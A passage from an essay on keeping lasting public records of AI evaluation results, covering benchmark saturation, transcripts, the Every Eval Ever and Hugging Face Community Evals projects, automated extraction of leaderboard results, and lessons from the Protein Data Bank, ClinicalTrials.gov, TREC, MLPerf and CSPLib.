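Studying how benchmarks saturate requires results from before they saturated. Akhtar and colleagues had to exclude BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of tasks, because they couldn't find sufficiently up-to-date results. Many of the leaderboards they did use were out of date or omitted new models. They also worked from a snapshot of the top scores, so they could identify which benchmarks had saturated but not trace how each one became saturated. Batzner and colleagues list this study among the projects that have already used data from Every Eval Ever, so some of the best evidence that the field is immature came from a shared record.

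Others can then build on such work with little computation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) combines the saturation study's public data with results from seven writing benchmarks, and the new calculation took seconds.

Old averages can also connect one period to the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a newer one. B's two results show roughly how much harder the newer test is, so a reader can compare A with C. This works only if some models took both tests, so a record that drops old models whenever it changes its tests breaks the connection. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Zhu's results call into question.

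Averages are much less useful for comparing the top models. If two models score 99% and 99.5%, the difference may be due to a few faulty questions. The most valuable records for comparing them are transcripts, which show everything a model wrote and did during a test.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts can reveal which of two models is better when both get the right answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the best three models from one half-year had all answered correctly. They then had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, drawn from the older models and from newer models that answered these questions correctly. They used the judge's verdicts to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions.

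Across 16 new models, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with guessing that each new model would match the older models' average. That guess is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones, so a fairer comparison would have added the usual rate of progress to it. Three other ways of using the transcripts, including having a judge score each one separately, did not do significantly better than guessing the average.

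Results also varied by subject and period. In mathematics and science, the judge did no better than the guess in four of the ten periods tested. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which solved problems differently from older models. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the error in science, coding and cybersecurity. Many companies don't reveal that reasoning, so a public record may lack the most informative part.

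Transcripts can expose other problems that a score hides. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on its earlier puzzles, the model's reasoning used the same number-to-color mapping as the ARC files, although the prompt had not mentioned those colors. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. Replays of GPT-6 Astra were still informative after its score reached 99.9%. ARC Prize could see that the model had invented a compact notation to track the games, and that in one run it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

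| What the record keeps | Use after saturation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the leading models | Dating when they reached the top | Can't reliably rank them |
| Average scores of older or weaker models | Measuring trends and connecting tests | Need known settings and models that took both tests |
| Answers to each question | Finding faulty questions and marking answers again | Show little about how the model got there |
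| Full transcripts | Comparing methods and spotting leaked questions | Often lack reasoning; judges can misread new kinds of model |

A test can also remain useful for evaluating other models after the leading ones have saturated it. ARC Prize's table lists several smaller models from October and November 2026 with scores under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, though it doesn't give the setup for each score.

Some old results deserve little space, such as bare averages from tests with faulty answer keys and scores from leaked questions. These can help a historian of the field, but they are not worth much money to check. The argument for recording now is strongest for results that nobody can produce again. Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can no longer test it, even if they later learn what they should have measured.

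### Is one central record a good idea?

Some may still object to putting the results in one place. Abbas and colleagues, who helped run Inspect Evals, warn that a central collection of evaluations could become a single point of failure. They say it could also lead everyone to run the same tests and miss important abilities, and that it could discourage new methods and spread its errors to everyone who relies on it. They still want a shared database of trusted results, which suggests they see these risks as manageable.

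Their warning applies most directly to shared testing code. If 50 organisations use the same faulty marking program, all 50 get wrong scores. A database that only stores results can't cause that mistake, and may help people notice it if the results come from different programs. But a database can introduce other mistakes, for example by giving two models the same name, and everyone who downloads the data will copy those mistakes.

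There is little evidence yet on whether a shared record narrows what people test. In Every Eval Ever, the 25 most common benchmarks account for barely a quarter of the results, so the database covers much more than a few famous tests. However, it mostly collects evaluations that people had already chosen to run. Narrowing could come later, if companies concentrate on the tests that appear on its front page. It can also happen without a shared record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) noted existing concerns that the creation of benchmark datasets was becoming more centralised.

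Several linked records would avoid some of these dangers. The Evaluation Cards site built by Reuel and colleagues already works this way. It takes results from Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions from the Auto-BenchmarkCards project, and model details from two public catalogues, and links them using standard names. The site shows the benchmark descriptions unchanged and stores its own labels separately, so another group could sort the same benchmarks differently without changing the originals.

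Linking alone doesn't protect against failure. Evaluation Cards gets its results from one database, which Hugging Face hosts, so the loss of that host could interrupt both. Protection requires complete copies at separate institutions. A correction to the original may never reach those copies, but if each one keeps the original entry's identifier, software can look for corrections and apply them. The extra work is worthwhile for irreplaceable results and transcripts, but less so for a website that displays them.

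### Cause or result?

The field's immaturity probably explains some of the missing record. New kinds of test need new fields in the record, and tests that had stopped being useful gave Hugging Face a reason to close its leaderboard. But immaturity can't be the main obstacle everywhere. Papers with Code built a large public record from 2018 onwards, when the field was younger, and its host's priorities explain its closure better than any dispute about what the tests measured. Even results on familiar multiple-choice tests often omit the temperature or prompt, which evaluators could have recorded without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

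The lack of a shared record also helps keep the field immature. Researchers can't find faulty questions if evaluators throw away the answers, and they can't measure how quickly tests become less useful if leaderboards stop updating. The studies by Kearns and Zhu show what researchers can do with saved data, though neither proves that better records lead to better tests.

Time alone has not solved the problem. In 2022, Ott and colleagues found that a large fraction of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language had quickly approached saturation. Four years later, Akhtar and colleagues found much the same among language benchmarks. The two studies chose their benchmarks differently, so comparing them can't establish whether benchmarks now saturate faster.

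Better evidence could show whether the field's immaturity causes poor records or results from them. If immaturity is the main cause, tests with settled definitions and stable scoring should have much more complete records than disputed tests of the same age and popularity. If their records are equally poor, money, credit and secrecy are more likely explanations. To test whether poor records keep the field immature, a conference could require half of its new benchmarks, chosen at random, to publish every model's answers. After two years, researchers could check whether the developers of those benchmarks had found and repaired more faults than the other developers.

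## How did other fields come to keep lasting records?

Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, started a shared record, the Protein Data Bank, in 1971, when their field was very young. It opened with seven structures and held more than 160,000 by 2020. Medicine, search technology and computer hardware also have public records that have lasted for years. Somebody in each field had to find the money, decide what people should submit and give them a reason to submit it, which sometimes took decades.

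### The Protein Data Bank

Each entry in the Protein Data Bank gives the positions of the atoms in a molecule. In the 1960s, scientists who wanted to share a structure had to post boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes. At a June 1971 meeting, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. He then flew to England to arrange help from a group that already ran a database of smaller molecules. *The PDB and the ribosome*, by a scientist who remembers the period, reports that it was obvious new structures would soon arrive much faster. The founders could therefore organise the archive while it was still small.

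Deposit was voluntary at first. After Hamilton died in 1973, his successor wrote to crystallographers to tell them about the archive. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) describes how deposit became compulsory. In the 1980s almost 200 scientists signed a petition to make deposit a condition of publication, and some wrote to journals directly. A committee of the International Union of Crystallography spent several years discussing what people should deposit and published guidelines in 1989. Nearly all journals that publish these structures eventually adopted the rule, and research funders came to expect deposit too.

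The guidelines recommended depositing the atoms' positions, but left the experimental measurements optional and let authors delay releasing their data. These concessions probably made the guidelines easier to accept, but without the measurements nobody could check a structure against the evidence for it. The archive began requiring the measurements in 2008. That change, along with suspicions that some structures were fraudulent, led its managers to convene a panel of experts, who designed new checks and tested them on about 70,000 structures. Many journals now require authors to submit a report of these checks with their papers.

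Changing the format took even longer. The original files followed the layout of an 80-column punched card, so the largest molecules did not fit in one file. A committee produced a better format in the 1990s, and the archive's managers adopted it in 1999. But many users objected, because hundreds of programs used the old format and people could read it without software. The developers of the main programs agreed to switch in 2011, and the new format became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019. The managers also converted the large structures they had previously split across several files, so the old records remained usable.

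Brookhaven ran the Protein Data Bank for 28 years. In 1999 a consortium of Rutgers University, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over. Since 2003, centres in the United States, Europe and Japan have maintained one global archive, and *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank* notes that each centre has its own local funding. Losing one funder would therefore do less damage than it would to a record with a single host. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy renewed the American centre's funding at $34.5 million over five years.

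Some of that money pays for curators, who check and annotate new entries. Burkhardt, Schneider and Ory (2006) complain in *A Biocurator Perspective* that even structural biologists don't understand the job well. Upkeep gets little recognition in that field too, but people are paid to do it.

The archive was also useful to scientists because they could use a known structure as a starting point for working out a similar one. By 2011 they were depositing more than 9,000 structures a year, which, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*, was more than in the archive's first 25 years combined. The founders had hoped the data would help researchers predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Almost fifty years later, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the archive to do this.

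### Clinical trials: registered but often not reported

In 1997 Congress ordered the NIH to create a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000 with just over 4,000 studies, most of them sponsored by the NIH, according to the agency's National Library of Medicine, which runs the site. Many drug companies did not comply. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reported that they were reluctant to reveal information they considered competitive, such as their study designs.

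Pressure for public records of clinical trials increased in 2004, when GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing trial results about the risks of an antidepressant for children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) cites the case to argue for a public register and the release of all results. In September 2004, a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would not publish ongoing trials unless researchers registered them by September 2005. The register had to be free to search and run by a nonprofit organisation, and *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time.

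Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. The site had taken more than five years to collect the first 13,153 and added another 9,561 in under five months. Some of this was a backlog, because the rule also covered trials already running. Still, eight years after the law, a threat from journal editors had persuaded many sponsors to register.

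Some registered trials had incomplete entries. In 24% of the records that companies added during those months, the primary outcome field was blank. That field states what the trial will mainly measure, and without it a reader can't tell whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering measure.

#### The duty to report results

In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the site as well, usually within a year of collecting the main data. The official timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*, lists penalties including the loss of NIH grants and fines of up to $10,000 a day. The results database opened in September 2008, but people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this in a rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

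DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial that they could identify as due under that rule. As of September 2019 there were 4,209:

| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018. The researchers suggested that sponsors ignored the law partly because regulators didn't appear to enforce it.

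In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, reported that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered had no results on the site. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA may have chosen its studies differently from DeVito and colleagues, so the fall from 36.2% to 29.6% is only a rough indication of progress. The agency's website showed that it had not fined anyone for missing results in the previous five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). By June, the commissioner who announced the reminders had left the job (Foley & Lardner, 2026, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*).

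That commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. This surely happens, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other nongovernment sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few, probably because they had staff who knew the rules. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which fits Makary's accusation better.

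University researchers also register trials more often than they post results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials whose main data collection ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% before the trial began but posted summary results for only 46%. They published journal articles on 69%, so many results were public without being in the database. The law required reporting for only some of these trials.

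Registering a trial takes less work than reporting its results. The US government estimates about 8 hours for a first registration and about 40 for a first report of results. The journals' threat to reject papers also has more force at registration, when researchers still hope to publish. By the time results are due, the paper may already be out, or the company may have dropped the drug and have no paper to submit.

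Even so, the register makes missing results easy to find. DeVito and colleagues could count the overdue trials because the sponsors themselves had entered the dates and other details that determined whether each trial had to report results. The researchers also set up a public website that keeps the count up to date.

Running the register cost little. The National Library of Medicine's *NLM Resources for ClinicalTrials.gov* (2008) lists about $3 million and 16 staff for 2007. Planning slides hosted by the National Academies estimated that registering more trials would add almost nothing to the cost, while a results database might add $10 million to $20 million a year, a figure followed by two question marks. The 2007 law authorised up to $10 million, but Congress had not provided it by early 2008, so the library moved $700,000 from elsewhere in a flat budget.

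### TREC: marking everyone's answers

Around 1990, search researchers tested their programs on small collections and had no standard way of comparing results. The largest popular collection contained about 12,000 documents. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a much bigger one. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, persuaded DARPA to let others use it. In 1992 NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), using a collection of about 750,000 documents.

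NIST gives every team the same documents and questions. Each team runs its own search system and sends back a ranked list of documents for each question. People then judge which documents are relevant, and NIST scores the lists.

Judging all 750,000 documents for each of 50 questions would take 37.5 million judgments, too many for people to make. NIST instead pools the documents near the top of the teams' lists, removes duplicates and has people judge those that remain. If 25 systems each contribute their best 100 documents for a question, the pool contains at most 2,500, so all 50 questions need at most 125,000 judgments.

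Researchers can reuse the judgments for years, but NIST counts any document outside the pool as irrelevant because nobody has looked at it. A later system that finds relevant documents by a new method may therefore get too low a score.

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how one team measured its progress by reusing an old test. The team ran each year's version of its search system, SMART, on the original 1992 test under the same conditions, and the results improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year up to 1997.

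The same study, which NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI, estimated the economic return on TREC. NIST and its partners spent about $29 million (in 2009 dollars) between 1991 and 2009, or roughly $1.5 million a year. RTI surveyed researchers about how much TREC had been worth to their organisations. After discounting later costs and benefits by 7% a year, it concluded that each dollar spent had produced at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure counts only organisations that answered the survey, and the higher one includes an estimate for the others.

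These figures could easily be too high. The calculation used answers from 93 people in the United States, nearly all of whom had used TREC, and people are not good at pricing something they got for free. But even if the respondents overstated the benefits threefold, the lower estimate would still slightly exceed the cost. The calculation also left out any benefit to people who use search engines.

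In return for their work, TREC participants received expert judgments of their own results and could read the papers at the conference, about six months before everyone else. Slides from NIST quote IBM as saying that what it learned at TREC helped improve its products. Participants also agree not to use their results in advertising, so a poor score does them less harm. RTI found that people at TREC discussed their failures openly, which it considered unusual even among academics.

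Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had revitalised the field but had less influence on web search from the early 2000s. Its collections had not kept up with the amount of data that search companies were using.

### MLPerf: competitors check one another

MLPerf measures how fast computer hardware trains and runs AI models. Engineers and academics started it in 2018, and Google, Intel and Nvidia submitted the first results that year. Since 2020 it has belonged to MLCommons, the consortium that later took over Dynabench from Meta. Member companies pay dues, and their engineers do much of the rule-writing.

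A chip maker could make its product look fast by choosing an easy model or stopping the training early. MLPerf's training tests therefore measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. In the "closed" division, everyone must use the same model. The "open" division allows other models, and MLCommons lists the open results separately.

Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own machines and submit the code and logs to MLCommons. Before MLCommons publishes the results, the other companies in that round can inspect them and object. Competitors usually have the expertise to spot a broken rule and a commercial reason to look for one. MLCommons also controls how companies may use the MLPerf name. Companies that advertise a result must identify the test and the round, and label any result that has not been through the review as unverified.

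Companies take part in MLPerf because hardware buyers spend large sums and want comparable figures. Members also help choose the next tests, so a company that stays out leaves that choice to its competitors. But participation is voluntary, and a missing result is hard to interpret. AMD launched its MI300X chip in December 2023 but published no MLPerf result for it until August 2024. In the meantime, buyers couldn't tell whether AMD expected a poor result or was still preparing its software.

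### CSPLib: many users, few contributors

CSPLib is a library of constraint problems, such as timetabling people and rooms, in which a computer has to satisfy many conditions at once. Ian Gent and Toby Walsh opened it in 1999 so that researchers could test their programs on more realistic problems. Twenty years later, Gent and Walsh (2019) reported in *CSPLib* that researchers had cited their original paper more than 300 times, but nobody had added a problem for about a year, and the highest-numbered one was 133. They wrote that people often use the library but few contribute, and asked what credit anyone gets for submitting a problem.

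Some of the difficulty comes from the design. A colleague persuaded the founders to describe the problems in ordinary language, because a formal description might rule out the best way to solve them. So users have to turn each description into a program themselves.

CSPLib has survived on little more than the work of its editors, who have twice handed it over to newer colleagues. The founders recommend such handovers because new editors have more enthusiasm and know more young researchers. The current editors have tried to attract contributions by making each problem citable and holding conference sessions where people write new entries together. CSPLib is much easier to maintain than a record of AI evaluations because it holds problems rather than test results, but it still lacks contributors.

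### What the lasting records have in common

The table separates the two duties at ClinicalTrials.gov because they had such different outcomes.

| Record | Why people submit | Who pays | Who keeps it | What they submit | Time until submission was routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Journals refuse papers without it | Public funders in three regions | Brookhaven, then a consortium | One molecular structure | About 20 years |
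| ClinicalTrials.gov: registration | Journals refuse unregistered trials; US law | US government | National Library of Medicine | A trial's plan | 8 years after the first law |
| ClinicalTrials.gov: results | US law, with no recent fines | US government | National Library of Medicine | Results tables | Incomplete after 19 years |
| TREC | They get a score and early access to papers | NIST and partners | NIST | Ranked lists for fixed questions | 2 years after DARPA's request |
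| MLPerf | Buyers want the results | Members' dues | MLCommons | A reviewed run in a dated round | Less than a year |
| CSPLib | Goodwill and some citations | Mostly the editors, with their time | Successive editors | A problem in words | Never |

The strongest records have a gatekeeper who can withhold something contributors want. They also have a steady source of funding, a named custodian and an agreed definition of what counts as one submission. CSPLib has custodians and a clear definition of a submission, but no gatekeeper or steady source of funding.

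TREC and MLPerf were also much quicker to set up than the two archives, the Protein Data Bank and ClinicalTrials.gov. The organisers of TREC and MLPerf ran new tests on a schedule, so they could fix the rules before anyone took part. The archives had to collect material from work that people were already doing for other reasons. Most proposals for a public record of AI evaluations resemble the archives, which suggests they may take longer to set up than their supporters hope.

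### Would the same arrangements work for AI?

#### Someone who can refuse

Journals have much less power over AI companies than over drug companies. Developers announce their most important results in launch posts and system cards, so rejecting a paper wouldn't stop them from publishing. Conferences could still require academics to deposit their results, which would cover many new benchmarks. Legislators could require the same of companies, though none of the main AI laws does yet.

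The owners of respected benchmarks may be best placed to require public records from AI companies. A developer can't get a verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games without the ARC Prize Foundation. Owners like this could refuse to verify a score unless the developer agreed to put the answers, settings and harness in a public record, with a delay for secret questions. A developer that disliked the condition could advertise its score on another test instead. The medical editors made this kind of evasion harder by announcing their rule together, and several benchmark owners would probably have to do the same.

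#### Someone who keeps paying

The lasting records cost little compared with the work they recorded. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year, ClinicalTrials.gov about $3 million in 2007, and the American part of the Protein Data Bank about $6.9 million a year after 2019. A database that stored AI results without running the tests would probably fall in this range, so the amount is less of a problem than finding someone who will still pay it in ten years.

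Members' dues are a realistic option because a consortium can reserve some benefits, such as a vote on the rules, for companies that pay. But members would then help write the tests for their own products. MLPerf handles this conflict fairly well because competitors check the results, and a slow chip is only a commercial embarrassment. A poor safety result could lead to lawsuits or new regulation, so members would have a stronger reason to weaken the tests. Public money would be less risky for the safety part of the record.

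#### A custodian who can hand it over

A record can outlast its custodian if another takes over. Brookhaven gave up the Protein Data Bank after 28 years, and the archive grew faster afterwards. Meta had the money to keep Papers with Code running, but no successor was ready when the company closed the site. An AI record could name a successor from the start and give it a complete copy.

#### A settled unit of deposit

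Lasting records are harder to keep for AI because a company can update a model every few months or withdraw it. A protein structure from 1975 still describes the same protein, and a drug is the same chemical years after its trial. MLPerf handles fast-changing hardware by publishing results in dated rounds and replacing its tests as they age. For AI, the equivalent unit is a single evaluation run, which Every Eval Ever already uses.

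Checking the submissions would still be difficult. Curators at the Protein Data Bank can use the known rules of chemistry to see that two atoms in a structure are impossibly close, but no comparable rule shows that a benchmark score of 84% is wrong. Longjohn and colleagues point out that general collections of machine-learning data cover many subjects and often lack a community of experts to review them. Their example is a small table of flower measurements. Researchers had used it for years before someone discovered that several versions with different numbers were in circulation, so published scores on it may not be comparable.

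#### Access to the systems

AI developers control access to their models, but TREC suggests a way around part of this problem. Its participants kept their search systems, ran them themselves and sent the output to NIST, which arranged the marking. AI developers could likewise run their models on a fresh set of questions and send in the answers, which the custodian could publish with the scores.

Outsiders would have to trust that the company had used the model it named and had not helped it. TREC lowers the temptation to cheat by banning the advertising of results, but AI companies want to advertise their scores. The custodian could catch some cheating at a modest cost by rerunning a random sample through the public version of each model, but this wouldn't work for models that companies use only internally.

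### The records that didn't last

These comparisons favor records that lasted, so the four conditions may also be common among those that failed. Papers with Code met three of them for years, and it closed when its funder lost interest.

Some government-backed efforts to keep records in medicine have also failed. Maine passed its own law in 2005 requiring drug companies to submit trial results, but repealed it in 2011. A US health agency ran a Registry of Patient Registries, a public list of projects that follow groups of patients over time, but stopped in April 2019 when the funding ended.

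Bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, may be a closer comparison for AI than any of the successes, because its researchers also constantly publish new programs and test them on benchmarks. Mallona, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics*, report that small groups usually build these benchmarks separately, and that parts of one don't work with parts of another even when both test the same task. They suggest starting a benchmark within one group and moving it to a shared system once its design is mature, and they warn that the shared system will need gatekeepers, computing resources and measures to build trust. Bioinformaticians have used the Protein Data Bank for decades, but they still lack a comparable record of how well their own programs work.

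## Can volunteers and automatic collection keep a record going?

Several newer AI projects are trying to avoid CSPLib's shortage of contributors by dividing the work among many volunteers and using software to do the copying. If they succeed, a record of AI evaluations might not need a paid custodian.

### How Every Eval Ever is run

Anyone can offer results to Every Eval Ever, the shared database of evaluation runs. A contributor uploads a file, software checks it against the project's schema, and a core maintainer reviews it before adding it. Batzner and colleagues explain that the core maintainers also look after the converters, release new schema versions and make the final decision on contested proposals. Community reviewers, volunteer experts, advise on proposals in their fields. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions if the community accepts them.

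Maintainers approve small changes, such as bug fixes and new optional fields, as they come up. A change that would break existing software requires a public proposal and discussion until the maintainers reach a consensus. If they can't agree, the majority decides, and the maintainers note the objections in the schema's change log.

The project handles disputes over results by recording both sides. Suppose an agent's developers object to a score that a contributor copied from a public leaderboard, because the leaderboard had used an outdated harness. The maintainers would leave the entry in place, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. They would not decide which of two valid runs was right. This policy saves volunteers much work and protects them from pressure, but it leaves each reader to decide which run to trust.

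IBM Research compares these controls to Wikipedia's. Wikipedia also shows a limit of volunteering, because its volunteers write the articles but a foundation with paid staff keeps the servers running.

Contributors get a place on a public list, and those who do substantial work also get co-authorship. The maintainers plan to offer co-authorship again with later releases. That would give people a reason to keep contributing, if conferences and journals keep accepting papers about updates to the same database.

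### Who has contributed so far

By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results from a little over a hundred contributions, or roughly 2,000 each, so it has grown mainly through bulk imports. The largest source is alphaXiv, followed by Hugging Face with 12% of the results.

Hugging Face's share seems to come entirely from the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. The database lists 27,444 results from the company, exactly six for each of 4,574 models, and that leaderboard used six tests. The leaderboard has closed, so this part of the database won't grow.

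Bulk imports can still be good volunteer work. Contributors have written at least 15 programs that copy results from particular leaderboards, including ARC Prize's and Terminal-Bench's. Someone can rerun such a program whenever the leaderboard adds a model, until the leaderboard changes its format and the program needs fixing.

The core team's share of this work is unknown, because Batzner and colleagues count results by the organisation that published them, not by the person who uploaded them. The paper's 48 co-authors come from about 40 institutions, so the project reaches well beyond one laboratory, but a few people could still be doing most of the work. Counting the contributions in the project's public version history would show whether they are.

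Activity appears to have continued after the launch. The Evaluation Cards site, which draws on the database, more than doubled in size between June and November, although one large suite of tests may explain much of the increase. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute.

The word "volunteer" is also slightly misleading. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich lead the project, and many other contributors work at universities and companies. They probably do some of this work as part of their jobs. The project pays little for their time, but it could lose them if their employers' priorities changed.

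### Community Evals, step by step

Hugging Face took a different approach in February 2026, when it launched Community Evals. Its website already gave every model and dataset its own page, so the company used those pages to store the scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes the process:

1. The owner of a benchmark adds a file to its dataset page that defines the tasks. The file can also specify the prompt and the scoring method. Hugging Face then decides whether to put the benchmark on its approved list.
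2. A model's developer adds a file of scores to the model's page.
3. Anyone else can submit a score for that model through a pull request, a proposed change that the page's owner can accept or close. The score appears with a "community" label while the request is open.
4. The benchmark's page collects the scores from all the model pages and ranks them.
5. A score gets a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the Inspect AI harness and produced a valid digital token.

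Contributors only have to name the dataset and the task and give the score, so "0.412 on GPQA-Diamond" is a complete entry. The date, the source and a free-text note about the setup are optional. This makes it easy to submit a score, but it doesn't fix the missing settings that make published results hard to compare.

People with an interest in the scores can also remove them. If a model's developer disputes an outsider's score, the developer can close the request that submitted it, and the score disappears from the page. A benchmark's owners can hide a model from the leaderboard, which removes the result from the model's own page and moves lower-ranked models up a place. Hugging Face's version control keeps a history of file changes, but few readers will look there. Every Eval Ever would keep the disputed score on display.

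#### How widely people use it

When Hugging Face announced the feature in *Community Evals* (2026), it planned to start with four benchmarks. By March, the *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), from the company's evaluation team, OpenEvals, covered 11. In October, the AI company VIDRAFT audited the 44 official leaderboards that had complete tables. The feature has clearly grown, although these counts are not strictly comparable because one benchmark can have several leaderboards.

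The same audit found 1,108 entries, about 25 per leaderboard, and none were marked as verified (Blanco, 2026, *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*). VIDRAFT, which competes on these leaderboards and held first place on 11 of them, also had only unverified entries. Anyone can repeat the count through Hugging Face's public data service.

The badge was the design's way of proving that others could reproduce a result, but after more than eight months none of the audited entries had one. Earning it takes extra work and a paid run, while unverified scores appear in the same ranking. It also requires Inspect AI, so benchmarks that use another harness apparently can't offer it. An unverified score may still be correct, and many entries may link to good evidence.

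The EvalEval Coalition, which runs Every Eval Ever, uses "verified" differently on its site. A checkmark there shows that an organisation submitted the results through its own account, according to EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. It confirms who submitted the results but not how they obtained them.

Community Evals also has little data on the best-known commercial models, because scores must be posted on a model's page, and companies that don't release a model's files usually have no page for it.

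The two projects now work together. EvalEval's converter takes results from Every Eval Ever, checks whether the model's page already has a score for the same test, and flags any conflict. A person must review the list and type a confirmation before the converter submits anything. Each score links to the fuller entry in the database, which remains there even if a developer closes the request. The coalition says the converter handles four benchmarks.

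Hugging Face builds and hosts Community Evals, and whoever submits a score pays for the test. The company also decides how fast Community Evals grows. In *New Benchmark Dataset*, the forum thread where people apply to join, Hugging Face staff told one applicant that they were limiting the number of benchmarks to build up the existing ones.

### Letting software read the papers

Papers with Code once relied on paid staff to sort papers by hand. Its revival uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards. When someone submits a paper, the software adds the topic, the code and the evaluation results. Niels Rogge, who relaunched the site, at first checked the results alone, starting with well-known papers.

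Software now collects results with so little effort that most of the work is in checking them. At two minutes each, checking the about 3,000 results from the site's first week would take 100 hours. Checking 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from graph machine learning, which trains models on networks such as molecules or links between web pages. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, built a system that had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers by 15 October 2026. It works as follows:

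- A language model reads each title and abstract and discards papers on other subjects.
- The software downloads the paper's source files and finds the tables.
- A second model works out which table has results for which dataset.
- That model then extracts the results for one dataset at a time and skips those from unusual test conditions.

Rereading the whole collection takes about three days on two graphics cards, so a university department could afford to do it regularly.

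Copying the numbers was the easy part. Ritzert had six language models extract results from the same ten papers and compared their answers in pairs. Outside one dataset with inconsistent units, the answers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. This shows agreement rather than accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake.

Deciding which numbers belong in the leaderboard was harder. On ten papers that Ritzert had labelled by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system found only 63.9% of the results it should have. It often rejected compatible results as incompatible. The 99.2% figure excludes some rows already known to be incompatible, so the true share of unsuitable entries is probably higher.

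Coverage is lower still if we count papers the system can't read. It needs source files from arXiv, which has about 80% of the papers from three leading conferences. If the other papers contain similar numbers of results, the system would capture only about half of the total:

0.80 × 0.639 = 0.51

#### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a record uses this system to extract 100,000 results, with the same accuracy as in the ten papers:

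wrong results = 100,000 × (1 − 0.992) = 800

missed results = 99,200 / 0.639 − 99,200 ≈ 56,000

An error rate of 0.8% sounds harmless, but it affects most of the leaderboards. Ritzert's has an average of 250 results per dataset. If errors are independent:

probability of at least one error among 250 results = 1 − 0.992^250 ≈ 87%

Errors probably cluster in practice, because a system that misreads one row of a table may misread the others. Clustering would leave more leaderboards completely correct and a few badly wrong. Ten papers are also too few to measure such a small rate with much confidence.

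Sorting makes the errors more damaging, because a score that is too high after the software copies it from the wrong column can rise to the top of the leaderboard and look like the best result in the field. A person could therefore check efficiently by looking only at the top ten results for each of the 111 datasets. That is at most 1,110 numbers, or about 37 hours of work at two minutes each, compared with 924 hours for the whole collection. This check wouldn't catch scores that are too low, which can make a new method look better than it is.

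Even with these faults, the collection has been useful. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the analysed papers listed at least one result that was significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method. Readers of those papers could easily have overestimated the improvement. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because Ritzert compared each result with the best earlier one, which may have been lucky, and treated methods with the same name as the same method. The problem was less common on a set of datasets whose maintainers keep a leaderboard by hand, perhaps because researchers choose better comparisons when they can look them up easily.

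Software can't extract what a paper leaves out. To judge whether differences were significant, Ritzert needed to know how many times each experiment had been run. Authors often put this number in an appendix, and finding it there required a more capable model. When a paper left it out, Ritzert had to assume four runs.

### When the missing contributors are experts

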